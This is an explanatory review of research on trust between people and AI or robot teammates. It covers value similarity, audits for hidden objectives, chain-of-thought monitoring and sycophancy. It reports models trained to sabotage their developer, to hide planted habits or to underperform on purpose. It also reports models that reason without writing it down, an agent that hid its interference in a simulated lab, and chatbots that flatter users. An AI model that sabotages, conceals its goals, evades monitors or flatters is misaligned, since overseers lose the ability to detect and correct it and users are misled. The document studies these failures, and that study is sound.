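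An agent's written reasoning can also reveal a problem that its good conduct hides. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The agent refused an employee's unauthorised order to release another AI model, as a loyal assistant would have, but its written reasoning mentioned the hidden goal.

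Reasoning that mentions no hidden goal is only weak evidence that values are shared, because a reader has to assume that the model writes down whatever decides its actions. That assumption is becoming harder to defend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and OpenAI expects monitoring of written reasoning to get harder as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly found, in its own tests of frontier models, that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, December 2026).

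### Asking for a self-report

Asking a model about itself works better than one might expect. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of risky choices and another on examples of cautious ones. The copy trained on risky choices then reported a greater appetite for risk, although the examples had only shown the tendency and never described it.

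*Self-interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) came closer to what the soldier wants. The researchers had models choose between options that differed in five attributes, asked how much weight the models had given each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights their choices implied. Training the models on examples of accurate self-description made their reports about other choices more accurate, including choices for which the researchers had not trained them to have any preference.

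The researchers checked the reports against choices, so the evidence for the reports is only as good as the evidence about the choices. If nobody has seen how a machine chooses when the threat is high, trusting its report about high threats means assuming that its self-knowledge extends to those cases.

Current models' unaided self-reports are often unreliable, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve them through training in *Introspection Adapters*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They fine-tuned, or further trained, nearly 700 copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to plant a known habit in each. Some copies downplayed fire risks, for instance, and others always chose the cheapest home. The researchers therefore knew the correct self-description for every copy. They then trained a single adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model responds, to make the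 copies describe their own habits. A further stage of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They hoped the adapter would also work on a model with an unfamiliar habit.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on the 56 models built for *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model has one of 14 planted habits, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to disclose it. An AI investigator questions the model and then makes ten guesses about its habit, succeeding if any is right. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool in the comparison. The adapter's lead may be smaller, since *AuditBench* reports 58% for its own best tool, which has another AI model write varied passages for the tested model to continue.

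The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but it also produced many false ones. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that other researchers had trained to perform below their ability. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for models without that behavior. If one model in ten underperformed on purpose, a single such answer would be right only about 19% of the time.

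The adapter was also better at getting models to describe recently added habits than older ones. In an experiment with two habits, models described them in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers had added the habit after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had it. This matters for a mixed team because a machine's way of trading safety against speed may well come from its original training.

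### Searching for a planted objective

Planting an objective also lets researchers measure how well a whole investigation works. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and had four teams that did not know the objective try to find it.

The objective was to score highly with reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The model exploited these graders' biases whether or not this helped the user. For example, it put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips, and broke coding conventions. The teams had to identify the single objective behind these oddities, not just list them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams succeeded.

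This result is encouraging, but only four teams took part, and three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people also cannot try again once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the task to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. Later researchers tried newer methods on the same model or on a reconstruction of it. To build the reconstruction, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents and then on demonstrations of the behaviour, and finally trained it not to disclose the objective.

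| Who or what searched | Result |
|---|---|
| Four human teams | three found the objective |
| One AI agent with chat, data analysis and tools for reading activations | found it in 13% of attempts |
| Many such agents with pooled findings | found it in 42% of attempts |
| An AI auditor with activations turned into text, but no training data | found it in 12% to 15% of attempts |
| The same auditor with other tools for reading activations | found it in under 3% of attempts |
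| An introspection adapter on the reconstruction, asked 100 questions | described 16 of 52 planted behaviours, never the objective |

The set-ups differ too much for a ranking, but access clearly matters. Bricken and colleagues found that searching the training data and reading activations were key to success. A soldier who receives a finished machine can do neither. Anthropic wanted a method that didn't need the training data, because the data behind a real problem might be very rare or might not exist as a distinct set. Without that data, its method did far better than the alternatives but still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

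The adapter's result also shows how much a list of habits can leave out. Someone who knew about the chocolate and the tips would expect more of both, but would need to know the objective to work out what the model would do under a grader with different biases.

Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind audit that resembles the checks Anthropic makes before it releases a model. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and a human researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

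The researcher got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others. The automated auditor's report and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had correctly described sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost in the overall summary and the averages because even the harmless variants sometimes misbehaved. The researcher found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An audit can therefore miss a problem that is in its own records, and these saboteurs were comparatively easy to catch.

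### Why finding one objective does not rule out others

In all these experiments, the organisers know what they planted, so they can tell whether an auditor found it. In most of them, the auditors also know that there is something to find. With a machine that someone wants to work with, nobody knows in advance what an audit should find, if anything. Bricken and colleagues ask how an audit could rule out serious problems that it did not find, and a success rate on planted objectives only partly answers that question.

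Suppose that one machine in ten has a harmful hidden objective, and that an audit finds 51% of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. A machine that passes the audit still has about a 5% chance of having one. If the audit finds only 22%, the chance is about 8%, not much lower than the original 10%. Sheshadri and colleagues found these average detection rates for their easiest and hardest groups of models, which differed only in how the researchers had planted a habit and trained the model not to disclose it. Nobody knows which group is more like a machine that picked up an unwanted objective by accident. Both rates may be too high for accidental objectives, since planting a habit by fine-tuning tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a model. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and no audit of planted objectives can supply the real one.

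The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. The investigator in AuditBench has to name ten suspected habits for every model, so it could never report that a model had none. To certify a machine, an auditor would need a method that reliably reports no problems when there are none. The adapter's invented reports show that this is a separate skill from detection.

Even a perfect certificate would have the same limit as a count of cheats, because auditors also look for things almost anyone would object to, such as sabotage or secret loyalties. The machine in the armour example has no hidden objective, so it could pass every audit described here.

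### The person's side of the comparison

Even if the inspection worked perfectly and gave the machine's weight on health as 0.65, someone would still have to compare that figure with the soldier's own weight to learn whether the machine shares the soldier's values. The example stipulated that the soldier's weight was 0.7, but a real soldier could not give such a number. Asked about priorities, the soldier might say that safety comes first. Taken literally, that means a weight of 1 and armour at every door with any chance of a threat, yet the same soldier goes in unprotected when the chance is 0.3.

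The soldier's choices are a better guide, but they have the same weakness as the machine's. Going in unprotected at a threat of 0.3 and taking armour at 0.7 show only that the soldier's weight lies between 0.59 and 0.77, so even someone who knew the machine's weight exactly could not tell whether the machine was too reckless or too cautious for this soldier. If the soldier's weight is 0.75, the machine is too reckless and will advise against armour at a threat of 0.5, when the soldier would want it. If it is 0.6, the machine is too cautious and will recommend armour at a threat of 0.6, when the soldier would rather save the time.

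More questions would narrow the range, as in Brown and colleagues' driving test, as long as the person has a settled preference. A soldier who has never had to choose between an injury and another unit's safety may not have one until the choice arises.

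## Do people trust machines that seem to share their values, and should they?

People decide whether to trust a partner based on perceived value similarity, which is how far they believe the partner shares their values, whether or not it does. Psychologists who study how the public reacts to risky technology have argued for more than twenty years that trust depends mainly on this impression.

### Trust and confidence

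Most people cannot judge whether a pesticide or a nuclear plant is safe, so they depend on the companies and agencies in charge. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, proposed that people trust those who seem to share their values on the matter at hand. They surveyed students in Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener, and the answers fitted the proposal well.

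Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, separated trust from confidence. They defined trust as a judgement that the other party would act as the truster would, which depends on similar values. Confidence depends on past performance. Lee and See's broader definition of trust includes both. Either can lead people to cooperate, for example by accepting a source of electromagnetic fields in their neighbourhood, the subject of their survey of 1,313 Swiss citizens.

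There is a good argument for putting values first. A performance record covers only situations that have already come up, and in the armour example, we could learn little from a hundred safe buildings about a dangerous one. A partner who really had the soldier's priorities, and the same information, would act as the soldier would in either kind of building. Knowing that a partner shares one's values is therefore most useful in situations the record doesn't cover.

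People seem to judge machines on both ability and morality too. In *Capable but Amoral?* (2022), Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues compared human and AI experts who helped with ethical decisions. Participants considered the humans more morally trustworthy but less capable. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students and found that the strongest predictors of trust were how expert they thought the chatbot was and how much ethical risk they saw in it.

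However, surveys don't establish whether perceiving shared values causes trust, because someone who already trusts an agency may assume that it shares their values. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) concedes that most studies in the field are surveys and provide little evidence about causes.

### An adviser's opinions and an adviser's accuracy

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested the theory by varying an adviser's values and accuracy separately. They asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and taking heroin. For each activity, the students saw estimates from two advisers, one typically off by about 5% of the true figure and the other by about 20%. The students learned the true figures for the first 16 activities and then judged 16 more without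 feedback.

Each adviser came with a photograph and answers to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". The experimenters made these answers either match or contradict all of the student's own.

Twyman and colleagues asked the students how much they trusted each adviser, but also measured trust from what they did:

distance from the worse adviser's figure / (distance from the worse adviser's figure + distance from the better adviser's figure).

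If the better adviser says 10 deaths per million and the worse one says 20, a student who settles on 14 scores 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. A score of 0.5 means both advisers had equal influence. The average was about 0.6, so the students had noticed who was more accurate but still gave the worse adviser a lot of weight.

Matching opinions also raised trust, both in what the students said and in what they did, regardless of which adviser was more accurate. This is good evidence for the theory, since the experimenters decided who agreed with whom. It is also a little alarming that students leaned towards the adviser who agreed with them when judging how many people die canoeing, which has nothing to do with an adviser's views on money. They also leaned towards advisers of their own sex and age group.

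Similarity also increases trust when the partner is a machine. In *Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You*, Verberne, Ham and Midden had 111 people ride with a virtual driver in a simulator. Participants trusted a driver similar to them more than a dissimilar one, both before and after experiencing its driving. As the title indicates, the similarity included looks, so the study did not test the effect of shared values alone.

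### Five advisers and a hostage

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tried to vary a machine's values directly. A questionnaire ranked ten values by their importance to each of the 89 participants. Each participant then met five artificial agents that advised them on entering a building to save a hostage. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but the remarks that followed expressed different values. One agent expressed the participant's two most important values, another the next two, and so on down to the two least important. For instance, an agent built on security and self-direction urged the participant to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but let the participant choose the equipment.

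Participants rated how similar each agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it. The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.46, which means that, leaving ties aside, the assessment with the higher similarity rating also had the higher trust rating in about 73% of pairs. More than 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had rated highest.

However, participants rated the agents built on their third to sixth most important values as more similar to themselves than the agents designed to be most similar. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore dropped their own grouping and analysed only the participants' ratings.

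That weakens the evidence considerably. The remaining evidence is a correlation between two opinions that the same person gave moments apart about the same message, and someone who simply liked the advice would probably have rated both highly. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements of the suggestions could explain the correlation.

The failure is arguably the more interesting result, because the researchers had each person's questionnaire answers and still could not reliably write an adviser that seemed to share that person's values. They suspect the situation was partly responsible, since security matters more than self-direction in a hostage rescue, even to someone who generally ranks self-direction higher. Participants may also have read different values into the remarks than the researchers intended. Either way, a machine can match someone's stated values without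 seeming to, and presumably the reverse can also happen.

### Changing only what people believe about the machine

If perceived values matter in themselves, changing how people see a machine's values should change their behaviour even when the machine stays the same. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested this with 149 people in India and the United States, who wrote short texts while OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested how their sentences might continue. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance of family, work and religion. The chart was based on GPT-4o's answers to survey questions, and most of the suggestions were unrelated to it.

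Without the chart, the AI supplied 36% of the final text. The share fell to 24% among people who saw the chart before being asked about their own values. It fell less in two other groups, who answered questions about their own values before seeing the chart, and those reductions were not statistically clear. Across all three groups, reliance fell by about 20% on average.

People whose values differed more from those in the chart relied on the AI less, as the theory predicts. One group saw the AI's values side by side with their own, which should have made any mismatch obvious, but this did not reduce reliance further. Part of the effect may have come from being reminded that the AI has leanings at all.

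### A machine that learns its partner's priorities

A designer who wants people to trust a machine could have it learn what they care about and advise them accordingly. Bhat and colleagues built such a machine for the search task behind the armour example. (In their version the protection is an armoured robot that goes in first.)

Their model treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose average is α / (α + β). After each site, α grows by a fixed amount if the advice turned out well, and β grows by a different fixed amount if it turned out badly. Suppose that both parameters start at 2, which puts average trust at 0.5, and that a success adds 1 to α while a failure adds 2 to β. One success would raise average trust to 3/5, or 0.6, while one failure would instead lower it to 2/6, or about 0.33. The amounts differ from person to person,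 so the model can represent how easily each person forgives bad advice.

Whether the advice "turned out well" depends on the person's values. It counts as a success if following it gave a result at least as good as ignoring it would have, given how much weight the person puts on health and time.

The machine can't see those weights, so it estimates them from the person's choices. It assumes that someone with trust t follows the advice with probability

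t + (1 − t) × p,

where p is the chance that they would have chosen the same action unaided. This chance depends on their weights. The machine starts with a range of possible weights and, after every choice, shifts its belief towards those that made the choice likely.

This formula implies that a machine has difficulty learning from a person who trusts it. For example, the person might choose the recommended action unaided 90% of the time under one candidate weight and 10% of the time under another. If trust is 0.2, the person accepts with probability 0.92 under the first weight and 0.28 under the second, so an acceptance is fairly strong evidence for the first. If trust is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.91, so an acceptance is very weak evidence. A refusal is nine times as likely under the second weight as under the first at any level of trust. The machine therefore learns mostly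 from refusals, which are rare when the person trusts it.

Bhat and colleagues first ran the model with simulated people. A mismatch between the machine's weights and the person's weights destroyed trust when threats were common, but did little damage to it when threats were rare. This result partly follows from how the model defines success, since differences in priorities matter less when risk is low, as in the armour example.

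A less obvious result was that trust was generally low when the person and the machine were both extremely cautious, even though their values matched. The machine judged its advice by what it expected to happen, while the simulated person judged it by what did happen. If the chance of a threat is 0.3, a very cautious pair should use protection every time, but at seven sites out of ten there is no threat and the protection only slows them down, so good advice often looks like a mistake to the person.

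### What adaptation gained

Bhat and colleagues then tested the machine on 24 students, each of whom completed three missions of 40 sites. In one mission, the machine learned the student's weights and adopted them. In another, it kept its own weights and assumed that the student shared them. In the remaining mission, it learned the student's weights but still used its own to give advice.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment and another, in which 30 students worked with machines that started from a good estimate of what people like these students usually want. The researchers had calculated that estimate from earlier participants.

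| Average result | Poor starting estimate, machine that didn't learn | Poor starting estimate, machine that adapted | Good starting estimate, machine that didn't learn | Good starting estimate, machine that adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Times the student did as advised, out of 40 | 28.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (7-point scale) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
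| Workload | 38.2 | 31.1 | 36.9 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 55.8 |

With a poor starting estimate, adapting raised trust a great deal. Learning alone achieved almost nothing, since the machine that learned the student's weights without acting on them scored only 0.45 for trust. Team performance, which the researchers scored by each student's own stated priorities, did not differ significantly between the three machines. (It did rise somewhat with adaptation, and a study of 24 people could easily miss a real improvement of that size.)

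Bhat and colleagues think performance barely changed because the screen showed the estimated threat at every site, which gave students what they needed to decide for themselves. They made much the same choices whichever machine advised them, and the adapting machine learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. The students trusted that machine more and believed they performed better with it, though the scores don't clearly support that belief.

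So a machine can earn trust by agreeing with its partner while adding little or nothing to what the team achieves. The rise from 0.42 to 0.65 did not reflect a better team.

The machine's adaptation still helped the students, who found the work less demanding and less frustrating. On a mission longer than 25 minutes, a less tired person might well make fewer mistakes. The experiment also gave adaptation little chance to improve decisions. If people couldn't see the threat estimate and had to depend on the advice, a machine that used the wrong weights would probably do them real harm.

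Their higher trust was not a mistake about values either. The adapting machine really was advising them by something close to their own priorities.

The case for adapting is weaker when the starting estimate is good. Students' trust was already high, adaptation did not increase it, and they were less willing to rely on the machine that adapted than on the one that didn't learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the machine seem less predictable. For people with similar priorities, fixed values that suit most of them may work as well as values adapted to each person, or better.

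### Agreement as flattery

The search machine adjusted its weights but not its estimate of the threat. Language models often go further and change their account of the facts, or of who is in the right, to suit the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how flattering AI answers affected people who considered hypothetical conflicts with someone else. Compared with answers that did not flatter, flattering answers raised people's moral trust in the AI by 0.59 points on the rating scale and their trust in its performance by 0.46 points. They also made people surer that they had been right and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 points.

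The rise in performance trust is the worrying part, because taking someone's side is not evidence of skill. In the Swiss survey on electromagnetic fields, trust in an institution's motives also directly raised people's opinion of its competence. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher thought that respondents knew too little about the institution's past performance to judge its competence any other way. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel have much the same problem, since they will rarely find out whether the advice was good.

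People also trust a machine less when it agrees with them less readily. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with versions of an AI that differed in how sycophantic they were. They rated their trust in the ordinary version at 4.26 out of 5 and in a deliberately objective one at 3.73. The researchers had already found considerable sycophancy in the ordinary version, and they think this may partly explain its higher rating. A developer who chose between the two by asking users which they trusted more would choose the more sycophantic version.

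The effect can last for weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one three-week study, people were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a sycophantic AI as to close friends and family.

Some users notice sycophancy and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one user who said ChatGPT's praise had convinced them that a project would succeed, and another who no longer trusted its evaluations. But complaints about trust appeared in only about 1.3% of the discussions, and other users welcomed the support.

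### When people want more than agreement

People don't always prefer the adviser that agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement on a decision from agreement on the reasons for it. The study measured the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

In one dilemma, a person must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who puts care for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. A second recommended it because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because looking after a friendship includes not overextending oneself.

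When people were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite course 40% of the time, the one that agreed with them on everything 31% of the time, and the one that agreed only on the decision 29% of the time. Those who chose the first may have wanted a second opinion they could respect. Park and colleagues can't confirm this, partly because they inferred each person's preferred decision from the values questionnaire instead of asking for it. Some people may have actually preferred the course that this adviser recommended.

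The preference disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisers would do. People turned down all three advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. Two of the advisers had argued from the person's own values in all eight dilemmas, but many people were evidently still unwilling to hand over control.

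People may not want an exact match with their own values. In *Zitten we op dezelfde golflengte?*, Palomo Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted a Dutch energy institution more when they saw it as less selfish and more concerned about the environment than themselves. If that carries over to machines, copying a user's values, including selfish ones, is not the surest way to gain their trust.

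An AI can also influence people whose values differ from its own. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), people decided who should receive a kidney, with advice from an AI whose values were either similar to theirs or not. When people disagreed with the AI, they gave way more often if its values were similar to theirs, but the dissimilar AI had the larger effect on their decisions overall.

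The dissimilar AI probably changed more decisions because it disagreed more often. Suppose a similar AI disagrees with someone in 10 cases out of 100 and changes their mind in 40% of those, while a dissimilar one disagrees in 40 cases and changes their mind in 20%. The similar AI changes four decisions and the dissimilar one changes eight, even though each disagreement from the dissimilar AI is half as likely to change the person's mind.

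### What shared values are a reason to trust

Advice about armour combines an estimate of the threat with a judgement about how much time protection is worth. Shared values are a good reason to accept the judgement, but they are not evidence that the estimate is accurate. The students who followed a like-minded adviser on deaths from canoeing did not make this distinction. A machine can make it easier by showing its estimate separately, as the search machine did, so that its partner can compare the estimate with what they find inside.

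Even in matters of judgement, matching a machine's values to those of the person working with it may be the wrong aim. Bhat and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the person's values are the best ones for the task. They suggest that full alignment may harm both performance and trust when the person is extremely risk-averse, and that a compromise between the person's values and the machine's might work better.

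An impression of shared values supports trust only if a machine with different values would have made a different impression. A colleague's values usually show in choices made over years, some of which required sacrifice, and few people could keep up a pretence for that long. A language model can express any values without giving anything up, and training it on users' approval encourages it to express whichever values its user holds. A model trained this way would seem like-minded to both a reckless soldier and a cautious one, so neither should take the resemblance as a sign of what it would do when their approval was no longer at stake.

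## Can agreed goals, rules and predictable conduct stand in for shared values?

If an impression of shared values is a poor guide to what a machine will do, perhaps a team can work together without one, as people often do. A surgeon and an anaesthetist may rank money, risk and family differently and still operate together for years, because they agree on what the operation is for, follow the same protocol and can tell what the other is about to do.

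### Trust as three running estimates

Hunt and colleagues try to define trust between people and robots so that either partner could measure it without comparing values with the other. Each team member keeps estimates of every teammate's capability, predictability and integrity. Capability is whether the teammate is the right one for a task in the current situation. Predictability is whether it acts in a way that fits the team's goals and principles and suits the circumstances. Integrity is whether it acts to support the team and those principles.

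The estimates start from past experience or rough proxies, such as a robot's appearance, and rise and fall during the mission. The team tries to "satisfice", or reach a level that is just good enough, rather than make the estimates as high as possible. The relevant estimates have to pass a threshold before the mission can proceed effectively.

Hunt and colleagues suggest changing a robot's integrity estimate after each event by an amount that experts choose for the context. Suppose a mission requires an estimate of 0.7, a new robot starts at 0.6, and the experts add 0.05 whenever the robot spends battery power to help its partner and deduct 0.2 whenever it saves power at the partner's expense. The mission can go ahead after two helpful acts. If the robot's first act is selfish, its estimate drops to 0.4 and it needs six helpful acts to reach the threshold. These numbers are made up, but real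 ones would also have to come from somebody's judgement of how bad it is to let a partner down.

Hunt and colleagues assess the integrity of each action, although the word usually describes a trait of character. This lets an observer score integrity without a theory of mind, meaning a model of what the partner believes and intends. A robot that saves its battery gets a neutral score if nobody needs help, but a bad one if its partner needs guiding out of a radioactive area. Its past scores form its reputation, which teammates use to predict what it will do next.

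Scoring what a robot did, rather than what it is like, avoids some of the trouble with inferring values from conduct. But the observer still has to decide which goal the action served. A robot that drives past a hazard marker may be saving power for itself or for a rescue it predicts will be more urgent.

In the scheme of Hunt and colleagues, people still use their values to judge an action's integrity, along with the team's goal priorities and codified principles. Robots use only the priorities and principles, so a person and a robot can score the same action differently. When values conflict over a goal, Hunt and colleagues expect the teammates to negotiate or a higher authority to step in.

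They propose an experiment but report no results from it. A person and wheeled robots would search an area together, scanning tags that give information about hazards. The robots would earn rewards for saving energy and the person for scanning every tag in time, so helping a teammate would sometimes reduce a member's own reward. At intervals, each member would rate whether the others were pursuing selfish or team goals.

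The group has since run experiments with people. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), participants worked with robots whose autonomy the researchers simulated, and then discussed the three elements. Most called capability the most important, and the next largest group chose predictability. Many doubted that integrity applies to robots, but around a quarter put it first, partly because they feared that a robot's goals might not match human ones. There is also less evidence about integrity. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that a set of earlier experiments on trust in robots varied how capable the robot seemed, but not whether it seemed willing to work as part of the team.

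Another weakness of a trust threshold is that trust can be high for bad reasons. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compared several simulated teams. The team with an unreliable robot ended up with the highest trust and the worst performance, while the most productive team had the lowest trust. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but under them a commander who waited for trust to pass a threshold would have sent the worst-performing team first. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), Webb and Hunt say that satisficing includes raising trust to the level that a changing mission requires, as well as repairing it after a failure. That is safe only if the robot has also become more trustworthy.

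### Working together without a common purpose

Drivers on a motorway coordinate at high speed with strangers who have different destinations and reasons for travelling. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, use this example to show how little people need to share to work together. The drivers almost certainly have no common goal beyond staying safe, and nobody has compared their values. They can coordinate because they follow the same rules and signal what they are about to do.

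In what Klein and colleagues call joint activity, the parties intend to work together, and what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet. Joint activity rests on what they call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to take part and to do the extra work that coordination requires.

Their example is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who does. Alice has to slow down, avoid running red lights and give up a quicker but more complicated route. If she never properly agreed to lead him, Bob may see her turn into side streets, conclude that she is lost and drive off alone, while she circles back to look for him. The compact requires each driver to tell the other before leaving the convoy.

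Three things then make coordination possible. The partners must be able to predict each other reasonably well. They need common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and keep repairing as the situation changes. Each must also be directable, meaning open to a partner's influence. When Bob flashes his headlights behind Alice, he directs her only if she slows down.

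Rules and familiarity can partly replace each other in making people's conduct predictable. According to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), skilled teams become predictable through long experience together, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead.

Common ground can also prevent failures that shared values can't. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which air traffic control gave pilots a series of altitude limits for their descent and then changed the runway. The limits still applied, but when the pilots entered the new runway, the autopilot dropped all of them. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or never understood what had happened. Twelve of the other 14 noticed too late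 to keep the aircraft within the limits. The pilots and the autopilot's designers presumably all wanted aircraft to respect altitude limits, but the pilots assumed that the autopilot would retain the limits after the runway change, as a human colleague would have.

The usual remedy is to let people see what the machine is doing and redirect it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that designers have to build in both from the beginning. One way to make a machine directable is to give it a policy, which here means a limit on what it may do, not the rule by which it picks actions. Software outside the machine enforces the limit, and people can change it during the work. Klein and colleagues point out that such limits bind a malicious machine as firmly as a well-behaved one. This makes policies attractive when the machine's values are unknown,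 though each policy covers only the kind of action that somebody thought to regulate.

The Basic Compact is harder to obtain from a machine. Its parties agree to relax some of their own short-term goals for the sake of the joint work, and to tell the others if they drop out. In the simulated laboratory from Anthropic's case studies, some agents blocked an experiment and told the team. Their priorities differed from the project leader's, but they kept to the second part of the compact. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke that part when it hid its interference, as it often did.

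So a team can coordinate with a machine that doesn't share its values, as long as the machine is open about when it has stopped cooperating. Such openness is a more modest requirement than shared values and easier to state, but it isn't much easier to check in advance, since a machine that is open now could still hide its interference later.

Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that no machine "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into such a compact. They thought machines might one day join in as a young child does, taking language too literally and missing nuance. Language models now handle language better than that, but their fluency is no evidence that they can be relied on to keep a commitment when keeping it becomes disadvantageous.

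### Predictable or responsive?

A machine that always does the same thing is predictable, but it may be a poor partner when conditions change. Chiou and Lee therefore propose judging machines by their responsivity, the ability to anticipate and give useful responses in varied situations. A responsive machine puts shared goals first, has the resources for its task, and gives timely warning when it lacks them. It also detects when its partner has missed a signal, makes clear who is doing what, and keeps track of changes around it.

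Chiou and Lee derived these criteria by grouping 15 known problems in work with machines under five headings. They were still checking the criteria against published studies and knew of no instrument for measuring responsivity. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) offers some early evidence from a pilot study, in which people trusted a responsive robot more than one that merely reacted, but only when communication with it was workable.

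Responsivity can conflict with predictability. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* warns that a machine that adapts to its operator may confuse the operator and become harder to predict. The adapting search machine may have had this effect on some students. Responsivity also depends on values. One of Chiou and Lee's criteria is that the machine should anticipate its partner's needs and preferences, and a machine that misjudges how much the soldier minds being injured will anticipate the wrong ones.

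### Handlers and their dogs

Wood argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust has never required seeing into a partner's mind. If a military system did its job in every test, under many conditions, people could fairly call it capable and reliable even if nobody understood how it worked. If it also held back whenever the target was unclear or bystanders were at risk, they could even call it ethical, at least in a loose sense. People trust one another in all these ways without being able to see into each other's minds.

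Wood argues that trust comes from familiarity. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about animal behavior. A tank commander can feel that something is wrong with a vehicle before being able to say what. Wood therefore wants soldiers to see themselves as handlers of AI systems, like dog handlers, rather than as users. They would be present when engineers train the system, and they would try to trick or break it, help investigate its failures and have a say in how it is retrained. They would also be responsible for what it does.

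Wood compares a retriever trained for hunting with a guide dog. Both will fetch an object on command, but the retriever bolts after it with little regard for obstacles, while the guide dog first makes sure that its owner is in no danger. The dogs have the same goal and command, but their training has taught them to make different trade-offs between speed and care. A handler who was there for the training knows which trade-off to expect without needing a number for it.

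People may never have needed to see into each other's minds to trust each other, but they have been able to reason from their own similar minds. A person can often guess what a colleague is thinking by asking what they would think in the colleague's place. Klein and colleagues note that this shortcut usually fails with machines. This makes the comparison with trust between people weaker than it looks.

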